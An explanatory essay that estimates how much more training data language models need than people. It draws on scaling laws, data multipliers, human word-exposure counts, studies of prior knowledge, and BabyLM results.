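# When could machine learning match human data efficiency?

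## What does it mean for a machine to learn as efficiently as a person?

A five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while developers now train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates the child's figure, a soft upper bound, by assuming roughly a million words a month.

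Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little training data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Measuring it requires specifying a task, a level of performance on that task, and what the learner already had when counting began. Comparing two word totals is not enough, because neither total is tied to a level of performance.

Frank suggests that much of the apparent gap in data efficiency between language models and children may come from differences in how they are tested. Researchers tend to test models on complex reasoning and children on simple exercises with a good deal of help built in. He still expects some gap to remain in a fair test, because adults pass most of the tests set for language models after encountering far less language.

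The target level of performance matters because extra data improves performance less and less. In a reference series from *q0* (2026), a paper on training small models with little text, average accuracy on three tests of science and everyday physics rose from 39% to 52% as the training text doubled from 100 million to 200 million tokens. Doubling the text from 1 billion to 2 billion tokens raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 67.6%. Raising the target from 52% to 67.6% therefore requires ten times as much data.

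The learner's head start is harder to determine. Frank lists three head starts that children may have: brains shaped by evolution, sight and touch and hearing alongside the words, and adults who talk with them and simplify their speech. A language model gets its head start from pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which it learns to predict text. A finished model can often handle a new task after a few examples in its prompt. It looks very data-efficient if we count only those examples, but very inefficient if we also count the pretraining data.

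Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, give two simple models of a better learner. If f(d) is the old learner's performance after d units of data, the better one might perform as if it had a constant multiple of that data, f(a·d), or a fixed amount more, f(d + c). They suggest the additive model for learning that carries over from another source, which roughly describes a child's head start from evolution and the senses. Suppose that head start is equivalent to a billion tokens of text (an invented number). After 10 million tokens of actual language, the child would perform like a learner with no head start and 101 times as much data. After a billion tokens, the multiple would be only two. Under the additive model, then, the ratio between the amounts of data the two learners need could differ enormously between age one and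 age twenty, although nothing about either learner had changed.

### The scaling law

Most of the measurements behind the trends use the loss, a narrower measure than human ability. The loss is the average error in a model's predictions of the next token, so lower is better. It is calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-seven chance would have a loss of about 1.95. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers measure a network's size by its number of parameters.

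Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that gives the loss from model size and amount of data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain of the next word in ordinary prose. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from using a finite network. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

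The exponents are well below one, so shrinking the data term takes disproportionately more text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to 240 data points recovered from a published plot and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. At one trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.085 (this and the following figures are my own arithmetic from the fit). Doubling the text to two trillion tokens divides the term by 2^0.366, or 1.29, which leaves 0.066. Halving the term takes 2^(1/0.366), or about 6.6, times as much text. Halving it again takes another factor of 6.6, so reducing the term to a quarter of its original size takes about 44 trillion tokens.

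Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 for b, and varying b by that much in either direction moves the 6.7 to between 6.0 and 7.4. The original fit, by Hoffmann and colleagues, put b at 0.285, which implies 11.4 times the data for each halving. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy mainly to an optimiser that had stopped too early. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fitted constants hardly change under three different ways of counting parameters.

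The shape of the formula is itself an approximation. It adds the size term to the data term, which implies that a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. *Skaling* (2026) tested a law that couples the two terms and found that it predicted losses better in most comparisons. On one large set of runs, the coupled law cut the error in extrapolating to more data from 1.98 to 0.88. Extrapolating to a human-sized training set is also risky, because the smallest training sets in the original experiments held 5 billion tokens, about nine times Frank's estimate of the language a well-read twenty-year-old has encountered.

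The law also assumes fresh text, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived their formula for a single epoch, or one full pass through the training set. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that with only 200 million tokens, repeating the data helps for a while, but then the loss on new text rises because the model overfits to the particular passages in the training set.

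Computation, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6ND for one epoch with N parameters and D tokens. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their result, took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is close to compute-optimal, which means it gives nearly the lowest loss possible for a fixed amount of compute. A developer with plenty of compute but little text would choose a different ratio.

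### Data multipliers and compute multipliers

A data multiplier is how many times more data a baseline method would need to match a better method. To measure one, Kim and colleagues trained models by a standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, tuning each as well as they could, and drew a curve through the best loss for each amount of data. Then they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero to discourage overfitting. Based on the curve, the standard recipe would need about 418 million tokens to reach the same loss, so the data multiplier is 418 divided by 200, or 2.09.

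A compute multiplier is how many times more computation a baseline method would need to match a better one. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If training a model to solve 40% of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million, an innovation with a compute multiplier of two cuts the cost to $5 million. Amodei wrote that every leading developer regularly finds innovations of this kind, most of them small.

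A method can raise the data multiplier while lowering the compute multiplier. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model, 140 times larger than the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens, and went through the text eight times. This saved data but used roughly 1,100 times the computation of a compute-optimal run on the same tokens (own arithmetic). If a developer keeps to compute-optimal training, a compute multiplier also saves data, but by a smaller factor. Model size and data then shrink in equal proportion, so a method that needs a hundredth of the computation needs about a tenth of the text. Reading that compute multiplier as a data multiplier would overstate the data saving by a factor of ten.

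Both kinds of multiplier depend on the baseline. The method in *q0* has a data multiplier of about 14.2 on test accuracy against its reference series, but the paper's own baseline already reaches 12.2 against the same series, so the new method improves on that baseline by a factor of about 1.16. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained a model on general web text and then on a small amount of mathematical text. Just replacing one standard training schedule with a better-tuned one multiplied data efficiency on the mathematics by 6.4. The same change multiplied it by 9.9 on computer code and 2.8 on instruction-following, so the multiplier also depends on the subject matter.

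There is one condition under which a data multiplier stays the same at every scale. If two recipes share the same E and the same exponent b, setting their losses equal gives

$$\frac{D_1}{D_2} = \left(\frac{B_1}{B_2}\right)^{1/b}$$

and the amount of data drops out of the right-hand side. Kim and colleagues found exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96 for all three recipes they compared, which is near enough for them to expect their gains to persist with larger training sets, though they call the fits noisy. With an exponent that low, a recipe that trims B by a third is worth about 5.6 times the data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) takes its multipliers from the curve for the standard recipe alone, and argues that either of the other two would give similar results, because all three have similar exponents and floors.

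When the shapes differ, the multiplier changes with scale. In an essay on AI software progress, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, reports that switching from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, had a compute multiplier of 6.3 at 10^15 training operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. A single innovation can therefore look like continuing progress for years just because developers keep training larger models with it.

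### What a projection needs

Any projected date for human-level data efficiency rests on three quantities. The gap, G, is the number of times more data a machine needs than a person does for the same ability. The yearly rate, r, is the data multiplier that a year of progress delivers. The ceiling is the largest data multiplier that a given kind of improvement can reach, however far developers push it. If the ceiling is at least as high as the gap and the rate holds steady, the time to closure in years is

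$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log r}$$

The time needed to close the gap grows with the gap's logarithm, so errors in estimating the gap matter less than their size suggests. If data efficiency doubled every year, overstating the gap tenfold would make the forecast 3.3 years too late, whether the true gap was a hundredfold or a millionfold. An error in the rate of progress lengthens or shortens the whole wait. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.4 each year instead of doubling, closing any gap would take about twice as long.

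Dividing the logarithms also assumes that G and r measure the same thing, which they usually do not. Researchers measure the human side of the gap by abilities, such as judging grammar or learning a game, but most data multipliers by loss. The evidence that improvements in loss carry over to abilities is encouraging but comes from small models. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, models with lower loss also made fewer errors on average across three question-answering tests. The size of a multiplier carries over less well than the ranking of models. When the same team continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text and tested it on mathematics problems, their methods were 17.5 times more data-efficient than the usual procedure, compared with at most 5.17 times for their recipes on general web text.

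A trend approaching a ceiling can look much like a trend without one, so the ceiling is easy to leave out. The 5.17 figure is an estimated ceiling for averaging more and more networks of increasing size. The five-network average that Kim and colleagues trained reached 3.75. For a single network with strong weight decay, they estimate that data efficiency would level off at 2.29 times the standard recipe's as the network grows. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had already reached 2.09.

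## How large is the gap between human and machine data needs?

Published estimates of the gap range from about a thousandfold to about a millionfold. Each divides the amount of text used to train a language model by the amount of language a person has encountered, so most of the spread comes from the choice of model and person.

### Human word counts

The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) estimates that a child is exposed to under 100 million words by age 13. It rounds up from an earlier estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The estimate includes speech that the child only overhears. The amount of speech addressed to the child is smaller and varies tenfold or more across cultures and social groups.

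Frank arrives at higher totals because he assumes more talk and adds reading. At his soft upper bound of a million words a month, a twenty-year-old has heard about 200 million words. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year for ten to fifteen years, which brings the most literate twenty-year-olds to about 400 million. His lower bound, for children who grow up with little talk around them, is around 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five and 30 million by age twenty. He points out that a child who hears much less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. People may therefore hear a good deal more language than they need.

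In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood. At that rate, sixteen waking hours a day would give 280 million tokens by age eighteen, so his total implies about eleven hours of language a day (own arithmetic). This discrepancy is small compared with the differences on the machine side.

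### Model token counts

Developers have trained models on far more text since Chinchilla, which used 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. Epoch AI lists 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. It lists 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 and 14 trillion for EXAONE 4.0, both from July 2025. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 and Meta about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, both released in the spring of 2025. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions for the frontier models of 2026 is an outsider's estimate.

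The three published estimates of the gap use these inputs:

| Estimate | Human side | Model side | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues | Under 100 million words by age 13 | "Modern language models", such as Llama 2 with trillions of words | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Frank | 30 to 400 million words by age 20 | GPT-3 with 0.5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla with about 1 trillion | At least 1,000 times for the most literate adults, up to 100,000 times for children |
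| Patel | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | "Close to a million fold" |

Patel's ratio of one million requires a token count in the upper part of his range. Ten trillion tokens divided by 200 million is 50,000, and reaching a ratio of one million would take 200 trillion tokens.

The next table compares each of four human counts with each of four model counts, assuming three quarters of a word per token. We calculated the ratios from the figures above.

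| Person | GPT-3 (0.5 trillion) | Kimi K2 (15.5 trillion) | Qwen3 (36 trillion) | Patel's range, high (200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read twenty-year-old (533 million tokens) | 940 | 29,000 | 68,000 | 375,000 |
| Patel's adult (200 million) | 2,500 | 78,000 | 180,000 | 1,000,000 |
| BabyLM's thirteen-year-old (133 million) | 3,800 | 116,000 | 270,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who heard little language (40 million) | 12,500 | 388,000 | 900,000 | 5,000,000 |

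The choice of model affects the ratio much more than the choice of person. The ratio varies by a factor of 400 between models (along a row) and by a factor of 13 between people (down a column). It also grew about seventyfold from GPT-3 to Qwen3. Developers used the extra text to train better models, and a ratio of totals doesn't measure that improvement, so the growth doesn't mean that training methods became seventy times worse.

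Some of the gap comes from training small models on more data than is compute-optimal. EXAONE 4.0 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens, or about 440 per parameter, while the compute-optimal number is about 20. Developers usually overtrain like this because small models are cheaper to run. By the scaling law as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, a compute-optimal model of about 100 billion parameters would reach the same loss on roughly 2 trillion tokens, a seventh of the text (own arithmetic). That alone would lower EXAONE's ratio to the well-read twenty-year-old from 26,000 to about 3,700.

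### Does sensory experience close the gap?

The counts above leave out what children see, hear and touch. How much data this adds depends on the unit. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over eighteen years, at sixteen waking hours a day, one eye would send about 470 terabytes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a recent open model, equates 48 gigabytes of text with about 10 billion tokens, or 4.8 bytes per token. At that rate, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens occupy about 170 terabytes (own arithmetic). Counted in raw bits, an eighteen-year-old has received more data through one eye than Qwen3 has from its training text.

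Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw bitrate meaningless because sensory input is extremely redundant. Someone staring at a screen in a room receives nearly the same picture for hours. He writes that attempts to measure the content of an image usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Suppose an image is worth 300 tokens and a person takes in one new image every waking second, which is a generous rate. Eighteen years then come to about 110 billion tokens, and Qwen3's text is about 320 times that amount (own arithmetic). Patel likewise puts the sensory data a person receives by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.

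A fair count would also have to include the pictures and sound that machines train on. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, says the models have been trained on several kinds of input since the project began.

Patel gives the stronger reply, arguing that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens cannot be what makes people smart. Gwern makes a similar argument, but he thinks deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, while their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. Neither cites a study for his claim.

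Even taken at face value, the argument has limits. A blind child still hears, touches and moves, and a deaf child still sees. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than his figure of 200 million tokens, but a child of fluent signers sees a full language, so the total need not be low. Deafblind people are the hardest case for the sensory account to explain. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and later earned a university degree, although she still had touch and had been able to see and hear until then. These cases show that human-level thought doesn't require an enormous stream of visual data. Since vision supplies nearly all of the sensory total, this removes most of the data that would close the gap, but it leaves open whether some bodily experience makes language much easier to learn.

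Researchers have begun to study the gap by giving models video from a child's point of view. In a 2024 study, a simple model learned to recognise objects such as a ball from one baby's camera. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report, describes a newer test, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, built by researchers at Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure. They gave models that handle both images and text about 1,000 hours of footage from cameras on the heads of babies and small children. The models did worse than expected on this footage, and worse than on tidy, curated data. A thousand hours is only about three months of a small child's waking life, so the models received less than a two-year-old has. Even so, the result makes it harder to believe that video is the only thing models lack.

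Recorded video also leaves out the child's ability to interact with the scene. The Gemini leaders pointed to interaction with the physical world and richer feedback when discussing why humans learn efficiently. Choosing what to look at next can in theory greatly reduce the data a learner needs, because it can focus on what it does not know. Gwern accepts the theory but doubts that children do this, since they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random, more slowly than an adult who plans.

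### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Evolution shaped the human brain before a child hears any language. Frank describes two kinds of proposal about what evolution supplied: built-in knowledge of objects, agents and events, or constraints on the brain's structure that lead an infant to basic concepts quickly. Either could replace a large amount of experience.

Anything evolution supplied had to fit in the genome. Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 megabytes. The figures differ because Patel's allows a full byte for each of the genome's roughly three billion letters. Two bits are enough to encode four possible letters, which brings the total to 750 megabytes. At 4.8 bytes per token, that is the size of about 156 million tokens of text, less than Patel says a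 person encounters by adulthood (own arithmetic). The genome also could not store a particular language, such as English or Turkish, because genes do not vary with the language a child grows up to speak.

The genome is too small to hold a copy of anything like a trained model's parameters, but its size does not limit how much experience a good starting point can save. For example, the expectation that objects continue to exist when hidden might take very little space to specify, while a learner without it might need many observations to acquire it. Patel himself suggests that evolution found the right settings and goals for learning, and that the learning happens within a lifetime.

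If he is right, evolution's contribution is part of the gap. Developers can also change how their models learn, and they would need a better learning procedure to match people. Subtracting evolution's contribution as though it were training text would leave an unsolved part of the problem out of the estimate.

### Models know more than any person

A language model's training set covers far more than one person, such as a lawyer or nurse, needs to know. Epoch AI's notes describe the data for Skywork-13B, a Chinese model, as roughly half English and half Chinese, and Qwen2's developers describe its data as spanning many domains and languages. A like-for-like comparison would measure how much text a model needs to learn what one person knows.

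Suppose, for illustration, that Qwen3's knowledge matched that of 1,000 well-read people who had read entirely different things. Together they would have taken in 533 billion tokens, and the ratio of Qwen3's training tokens to human tokens would fall from 68,000 to 68. Real people read many of the same things, so the reduction for 1,000 of them would be smaller. Nobody has measured how many people's knowledge a model holds.

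If reading about contract law and chemistry helps a model reason about everything else, then restricting it to the amount of text one person encounters would weaken its reasoning as well as narrow its knowledge. Frank wrote in 2023 that models with human-sized training sets produced incoherent text at best and could not learn a new task from a prompt. BabyLM entrants have since done better than that description suggests on tests of grammar. Their results are directly relevant because the rules limit every model to about as many words as a child encounters.

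Measured by next-token prediction loss, which scaling laws use, the gap may not exist. Gwern notes that even tiny language models such as GPT-2 appear to predict the next token better than people do, but they do far worse than people on tests and practical work. A model lowers its loss with each name, date and stock phrase it memorises, while people, he suggests, seem to predict the more important words better. Matching a human's loss is therefore too easy a target, and a useful projection of the gap has to be based on what people can do.

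### What do people bring to a new task?

In Patel's example, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Including the previous sixteen years of waking life, about 93,000 hours, increases the human total by a factor of almost 5,000 (own arithmetic). Patel replies that the self-driving companies Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data than even this larger total. The gap for driving therefore remains when earlier experience is counted, but for most tasks nobody knows how much that experience contributes.

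In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a simple platform game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile creature, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game to remove familiar visual cues but kept the layout, rules and shortest route to the door the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online, told them which keys to press but nothing about the goal, and gave them up to 30 minutes.

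| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meaning of objects: ladders, key and enemies became plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meaning reversed: enemies and spikes became coins and ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which things are objects: decoy blocks covered the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| What surfaces allow: textures filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
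| Similarity: platforms and ladders no longer looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| How ladders work: climbing took an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Meaning, objects, surfaces and similarity masked together | 20 | 40 |

The players' movements show how they had used the cues. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door. When both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did so. Players no longer knew the goal of the game and had to find it by wandering. With all the main visual cues gone, they visited about nine times as many different positions as in the original, and their paths became almost random. Many said they could only finish by memorising the game.

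Dubey and colleagues also changed two cues that do not depend on recognising objects. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised the average time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. General expectations mattered more than specific knowledge. Players slowed down more when they could not assume that distinct-looking things are worth visiting, or that things that look alike behave alike, than when they could not use their knowledge that keys open doors.

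The machine comparison used learning agents that start untrained and improve by trial and reward. The full game was too hard for them, so the researchers used a smaller one. Two standard methods were still far from solving it after 10 million steps, and the agent that succeeded had an added reward for curiosity. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect that agent's performance, but masking similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same visual detectors everywhere in a picture and so has a built-in assumption of similarity.

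In the smaller game, forty people finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version without the visual cues for what objects mean and which surfaces can be used, and took about 6,500. The agent needed about 4 million for each version. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the familiar version and about 600 times as many in the one without cues (own arithmetic), so changing only the pictures cut the gap by about half.

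Masking the four main kinds of visual cue together slowed people elevenfold on the larger game. If the same factor applied to the smaller game, a gap of about 120-fold would remain. This estimate could be too high, because many participants gave up on the hardest version and the 20-minute average may leave out the slowest. Those who stayed also still knew about gravity, arrow keys and games in general. When Dubey and colleagues reversed gravity and scrambled the controls as well, they had great trouble finishing a game that they had built and played hundreds of times. The estimate could also be too low, because the agent's average covers only the five runs that succeeded.

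Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward because it came across rewards hidden in the seemingly empty space.

Pretraining gives a language model a head start too, so it should learn new things from little data. Gwern thinks it does, and that neural networks look roughly as good as people in like-for-like comparisons, such as learning from examples in a prompt or picking up an unfamiliar language from a grammar book. Patel argues that commercial training shows the opposite, because developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. He adds that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem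 that a student would try once or twice.

They are partly describing different kinds of learning. A model can use what is in its prompt without changing its parameters, while the training Patel describes has to change them permanently and make the skill reliable for millions of users. His comparison is closer to what an employer means by learning a job, but it holds the model to a higher standard than any student has to meet.

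### A range for the gap

Projections of a closing date can start from three values of the gap, G. A low value of 1,000 is defensible because the compute-optimal equivalent of EXAONE 4.0 uses about 3,700 times the well-read twenty-year-old's exposure, and dividing by three or four to account for the model's wider knowledge brings the ratio to roughly 1,000. A middle value of 30,000 comes from comparing the same twenty-year-old with Kimi K2, without any discount. The high value, one million, is Patel's figure and requires both a low estimate of human exposure and a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. Counting sensory input would allow a value near 300, but only if every second of sight is treated as useful training data. The low, middle and high values correspond to about ten, fifteen and twenty doublings of data efficiency.

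## How much data do particular abilities need?

Researchers can measure the gap for one ability at a time, as well as for all human abilities together. They train the same kind of network on increasing amounts of data, test each network on that ability, plot the scores against the amount of data, and extend the curve until it reaches the human score.

### Grammar

The most pessimistic estimate for grammar comes from van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*. They trained 125 LSTMs on Wikipedia text, one for each combination of five network sizes, five amounts of text from 2 million to 80 million words, and five samples at each amount. They gave each network pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a verb or pronoun agreed with its subject, such as "the author laughs" and "the author laugh". A network got a pair right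 if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

Networks trained on at least 10 million words scored above 99% when the verb stood next to its subject, but accuracy levelled off at around 70% on sentences such as "the movies the security guard has are good". When a clause came between "himself" or "themselves" and the noun it referred to, accuracy stayed between 61% and 76%, whatever the size of the network or the amount of text.

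To project how much text would bring the networks up to human accuracy, the researchers assumed that every further doubling of the text would remove the same percentage of the remaining errors. If the network's error rate is e, the human error rate is h, and each doubling removes a share s of the errors, the number of doublings needed is

$$n = \frac{\log(e/h)}{-\log(1-s)}$$

and the text has to grow by a factor of 2^n. Suppose a network is wrong 20% of the time where people are wrong 10% of the time (invented figures). If each doubling removes a tenth of the errors, the network needs 6.6 doublings, or about 96 times as much text. If each doubling removes a twentieth, it needs 13.5 doublings, or nearly 12,000 times as much. A small error in measuring s therefore becomes an enormous error in the projection.

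Van Schijndel and colleagues took s from the step between 20 million and 40 million words, which brought the largest improvement after the initial jump from 2 million to 10 million. On that basis, every construction that the networks had not yet mastered would need over 10 billion tokens. They also repeated the calculation with the improvement from two other doublings:

| Construction | Tokens needed, judging by 10 to 20 million words | By 20 to 40 million | By 40 to 80 million |
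|---|---|---|---|
| "The authors know many different languages and have/has books" | 4 × 10^78 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^16 |
| "The movie that the guards like has/have drama" | 7 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 |
| "The authors laugh and have/has books" | Never (errors rose) | 9 × 10^31 | 10^22 |
| "Himself" or "themselves" in a simple sentence | Never (errors rose) | 6 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 |

The projections for the first construction differ by 68 orders of magnitude. For the third, the researchers' statistical test found no evidence that going from 20 million to 40 million words had improved accuracy, so the projection of 9 × 10^31 tokens may be an extrapolation from noise. The projections also depend heavily on the target accuracy. Human error rates on agreement approach 25% in some contexts, so human-level accuracy can be well short of perfect. Raising the target for the second construction from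 human accuracy to 99.99% increases the projection from 2 × 10^10 to 10^19 tokens.

Two early transformers, GPT and BERT, had trained on 1 billion and 3.3 billion words, yet they did no better than the LSTMs in seven of the ten tests of subject-verb agreement. The tests put BERT at a disadvantage, because it learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides but here saw only the words before the verb. Another researcher had reported much better results when BERT could see the rest of the sentence.

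### Which abilities take billions of words?

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) plotted learning curves for several abilities. They compared versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. They also checked whether a small classifier could read features such as parts of speech from the models' internal states. They tested practical language understanding with five tasks from SuperGLUE, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and judging whether one statement follows from another.

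On BLiMP, the models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of people. Training on 300 times as much text added only 6 points. The models learned agreement almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Constructions in which a question word or relative pronoun is far from its verb took up to 100 million words to learn. At 30 billion words, the models had still not properly learned the rules for quantifiers, which make "nobody ate more than two cookies" acceptable and "nobody ate at least two cookies" odd.

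The features inside the models improved in a similar way. Those for syntax made 90% of their gains with about 10 million words of training data, while those for meaning were still improving slightly at 100 million. These percentages are relative to the best model tested, so they show when RoBERTa stopped improving, not when it reached human level.

Understanding took far more text. On most of the SuperGLUE tests, scores rose fastest beyond 1 billion words and, with one possible exception, showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Scores on a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to improved significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people acquire common sense mostly outside language, so a learner restricted to text needs much more of it. They also suggest that a model may represent a grammatical feature long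 before it can use it to solve a problem.

Some of the apparent need for billions of words may be a need for more passes through the same text. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues discuss, Raffel and colleagues found that a different transformer did about as well on such tests with 500 million words as with 34 billion. They kept the total amount of training the same, so the model went through the smaller collection many times, whereas Zhang's models stopped training early.

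### Training on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge has tested what better methods can achieve with a fixed amount of text. Entrants to its Strict-Small track may use up to 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The Strict track allows 100 million, the organisers' upper estimate of what a child hears by age thirteen. Over half of the text the organisers supplied for the first round, in 2023, was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was suitable for children. Repeated passes did not count towards the word limit, and neither did text generated by a model trained only on the permitted words.

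ELC-BERT won both text tracks in 2023. It combined several earlier refinements to the transformer and let each layer draw on a weighted sum of the outputs of all the layers below it. Warstadt and colleagues ran the same tests on two models that had trained on far more text:

| Model | Training text | BLiMP (%) | Understanding tests (%) | Preference for grammatical rules (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
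| Best Strict-Small baseline | 10 million words | 63 | 62 | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 80 | 74 | 0.29 |
| Best Strict baseline | 100 million words | 75 | 70 | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict | 100 million words | 85 | 78 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | About 30 billion words | 87 | 79 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 | 0.26 |

People score about 89% on BLiMP. ELC-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than the best baseline did with 100 million, so its data multiplier on this test was more than ten. The models trained with good methods on 100 million words or more all score between 84% and 87%. Among these models, the amount of text no longer predicts the score, so the table doesn't show how much text a model would need to reach the human score.

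The last column comes from a test of how models generalise. Researchers give a model further training on examples that fit two rules, one about grammar and one about surface form. For instance, every sentence with a positive label might contain both an adjective and the word "the". The researchers then use new sentences to test which rule the model has adopted. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule. Earlier work found that models like RoBERTa need over a billion words before they favour grammatical rules overall. ELC-BERT did so with 10 million.

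ELC-BERT's higher overall score (0.74, against 0.71 for Llama 2) doesn't mean it was the better model. Its lead came from the test of grammatical rules, and Llama 2 was slightly ahead on the other tests combined (own arithmetic). The setup of the tests of understanding also favoured the small models. The organisers removed questions containing words that were rare or absent in the 10-million-word collection, and the small models received extra training on each task, while Llama 2 only saw examples in its prompt. Without that extra training, the organisers' baselines scored no better than chance.

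The winner had also gone through its 100 million words over 450 times, or more than 45 billion words in total (own arithmetic). The version with 10 million words made over 2,000 passes. Children revisit memories, but they don't hear everything said to them in childhood hundreds of times. Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers (2025) conclude that models can learn robust grammatical generalisations from a human amount of text, but not yet in a way that plausibly resembles how people learn.

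Thirteen of the 31 teams in 2023 tried curriculum learning, which presents easier text first, and most found no consistent gain.

In the second round, GPT-BERT won both text tracks by training one network both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) gives its BLiMP scores as 86.1% with 100 million words and 81.2% with 10 million. The higher score is within 2.5 points of people's, but the best entry of 2023 had already reached 86%. Entries did worse on EWoK, which tests knowledge of the world by asking models to choose the more plausible of two situations. The best entry scored 58.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Scores rose with the amount of computation that entrants used.

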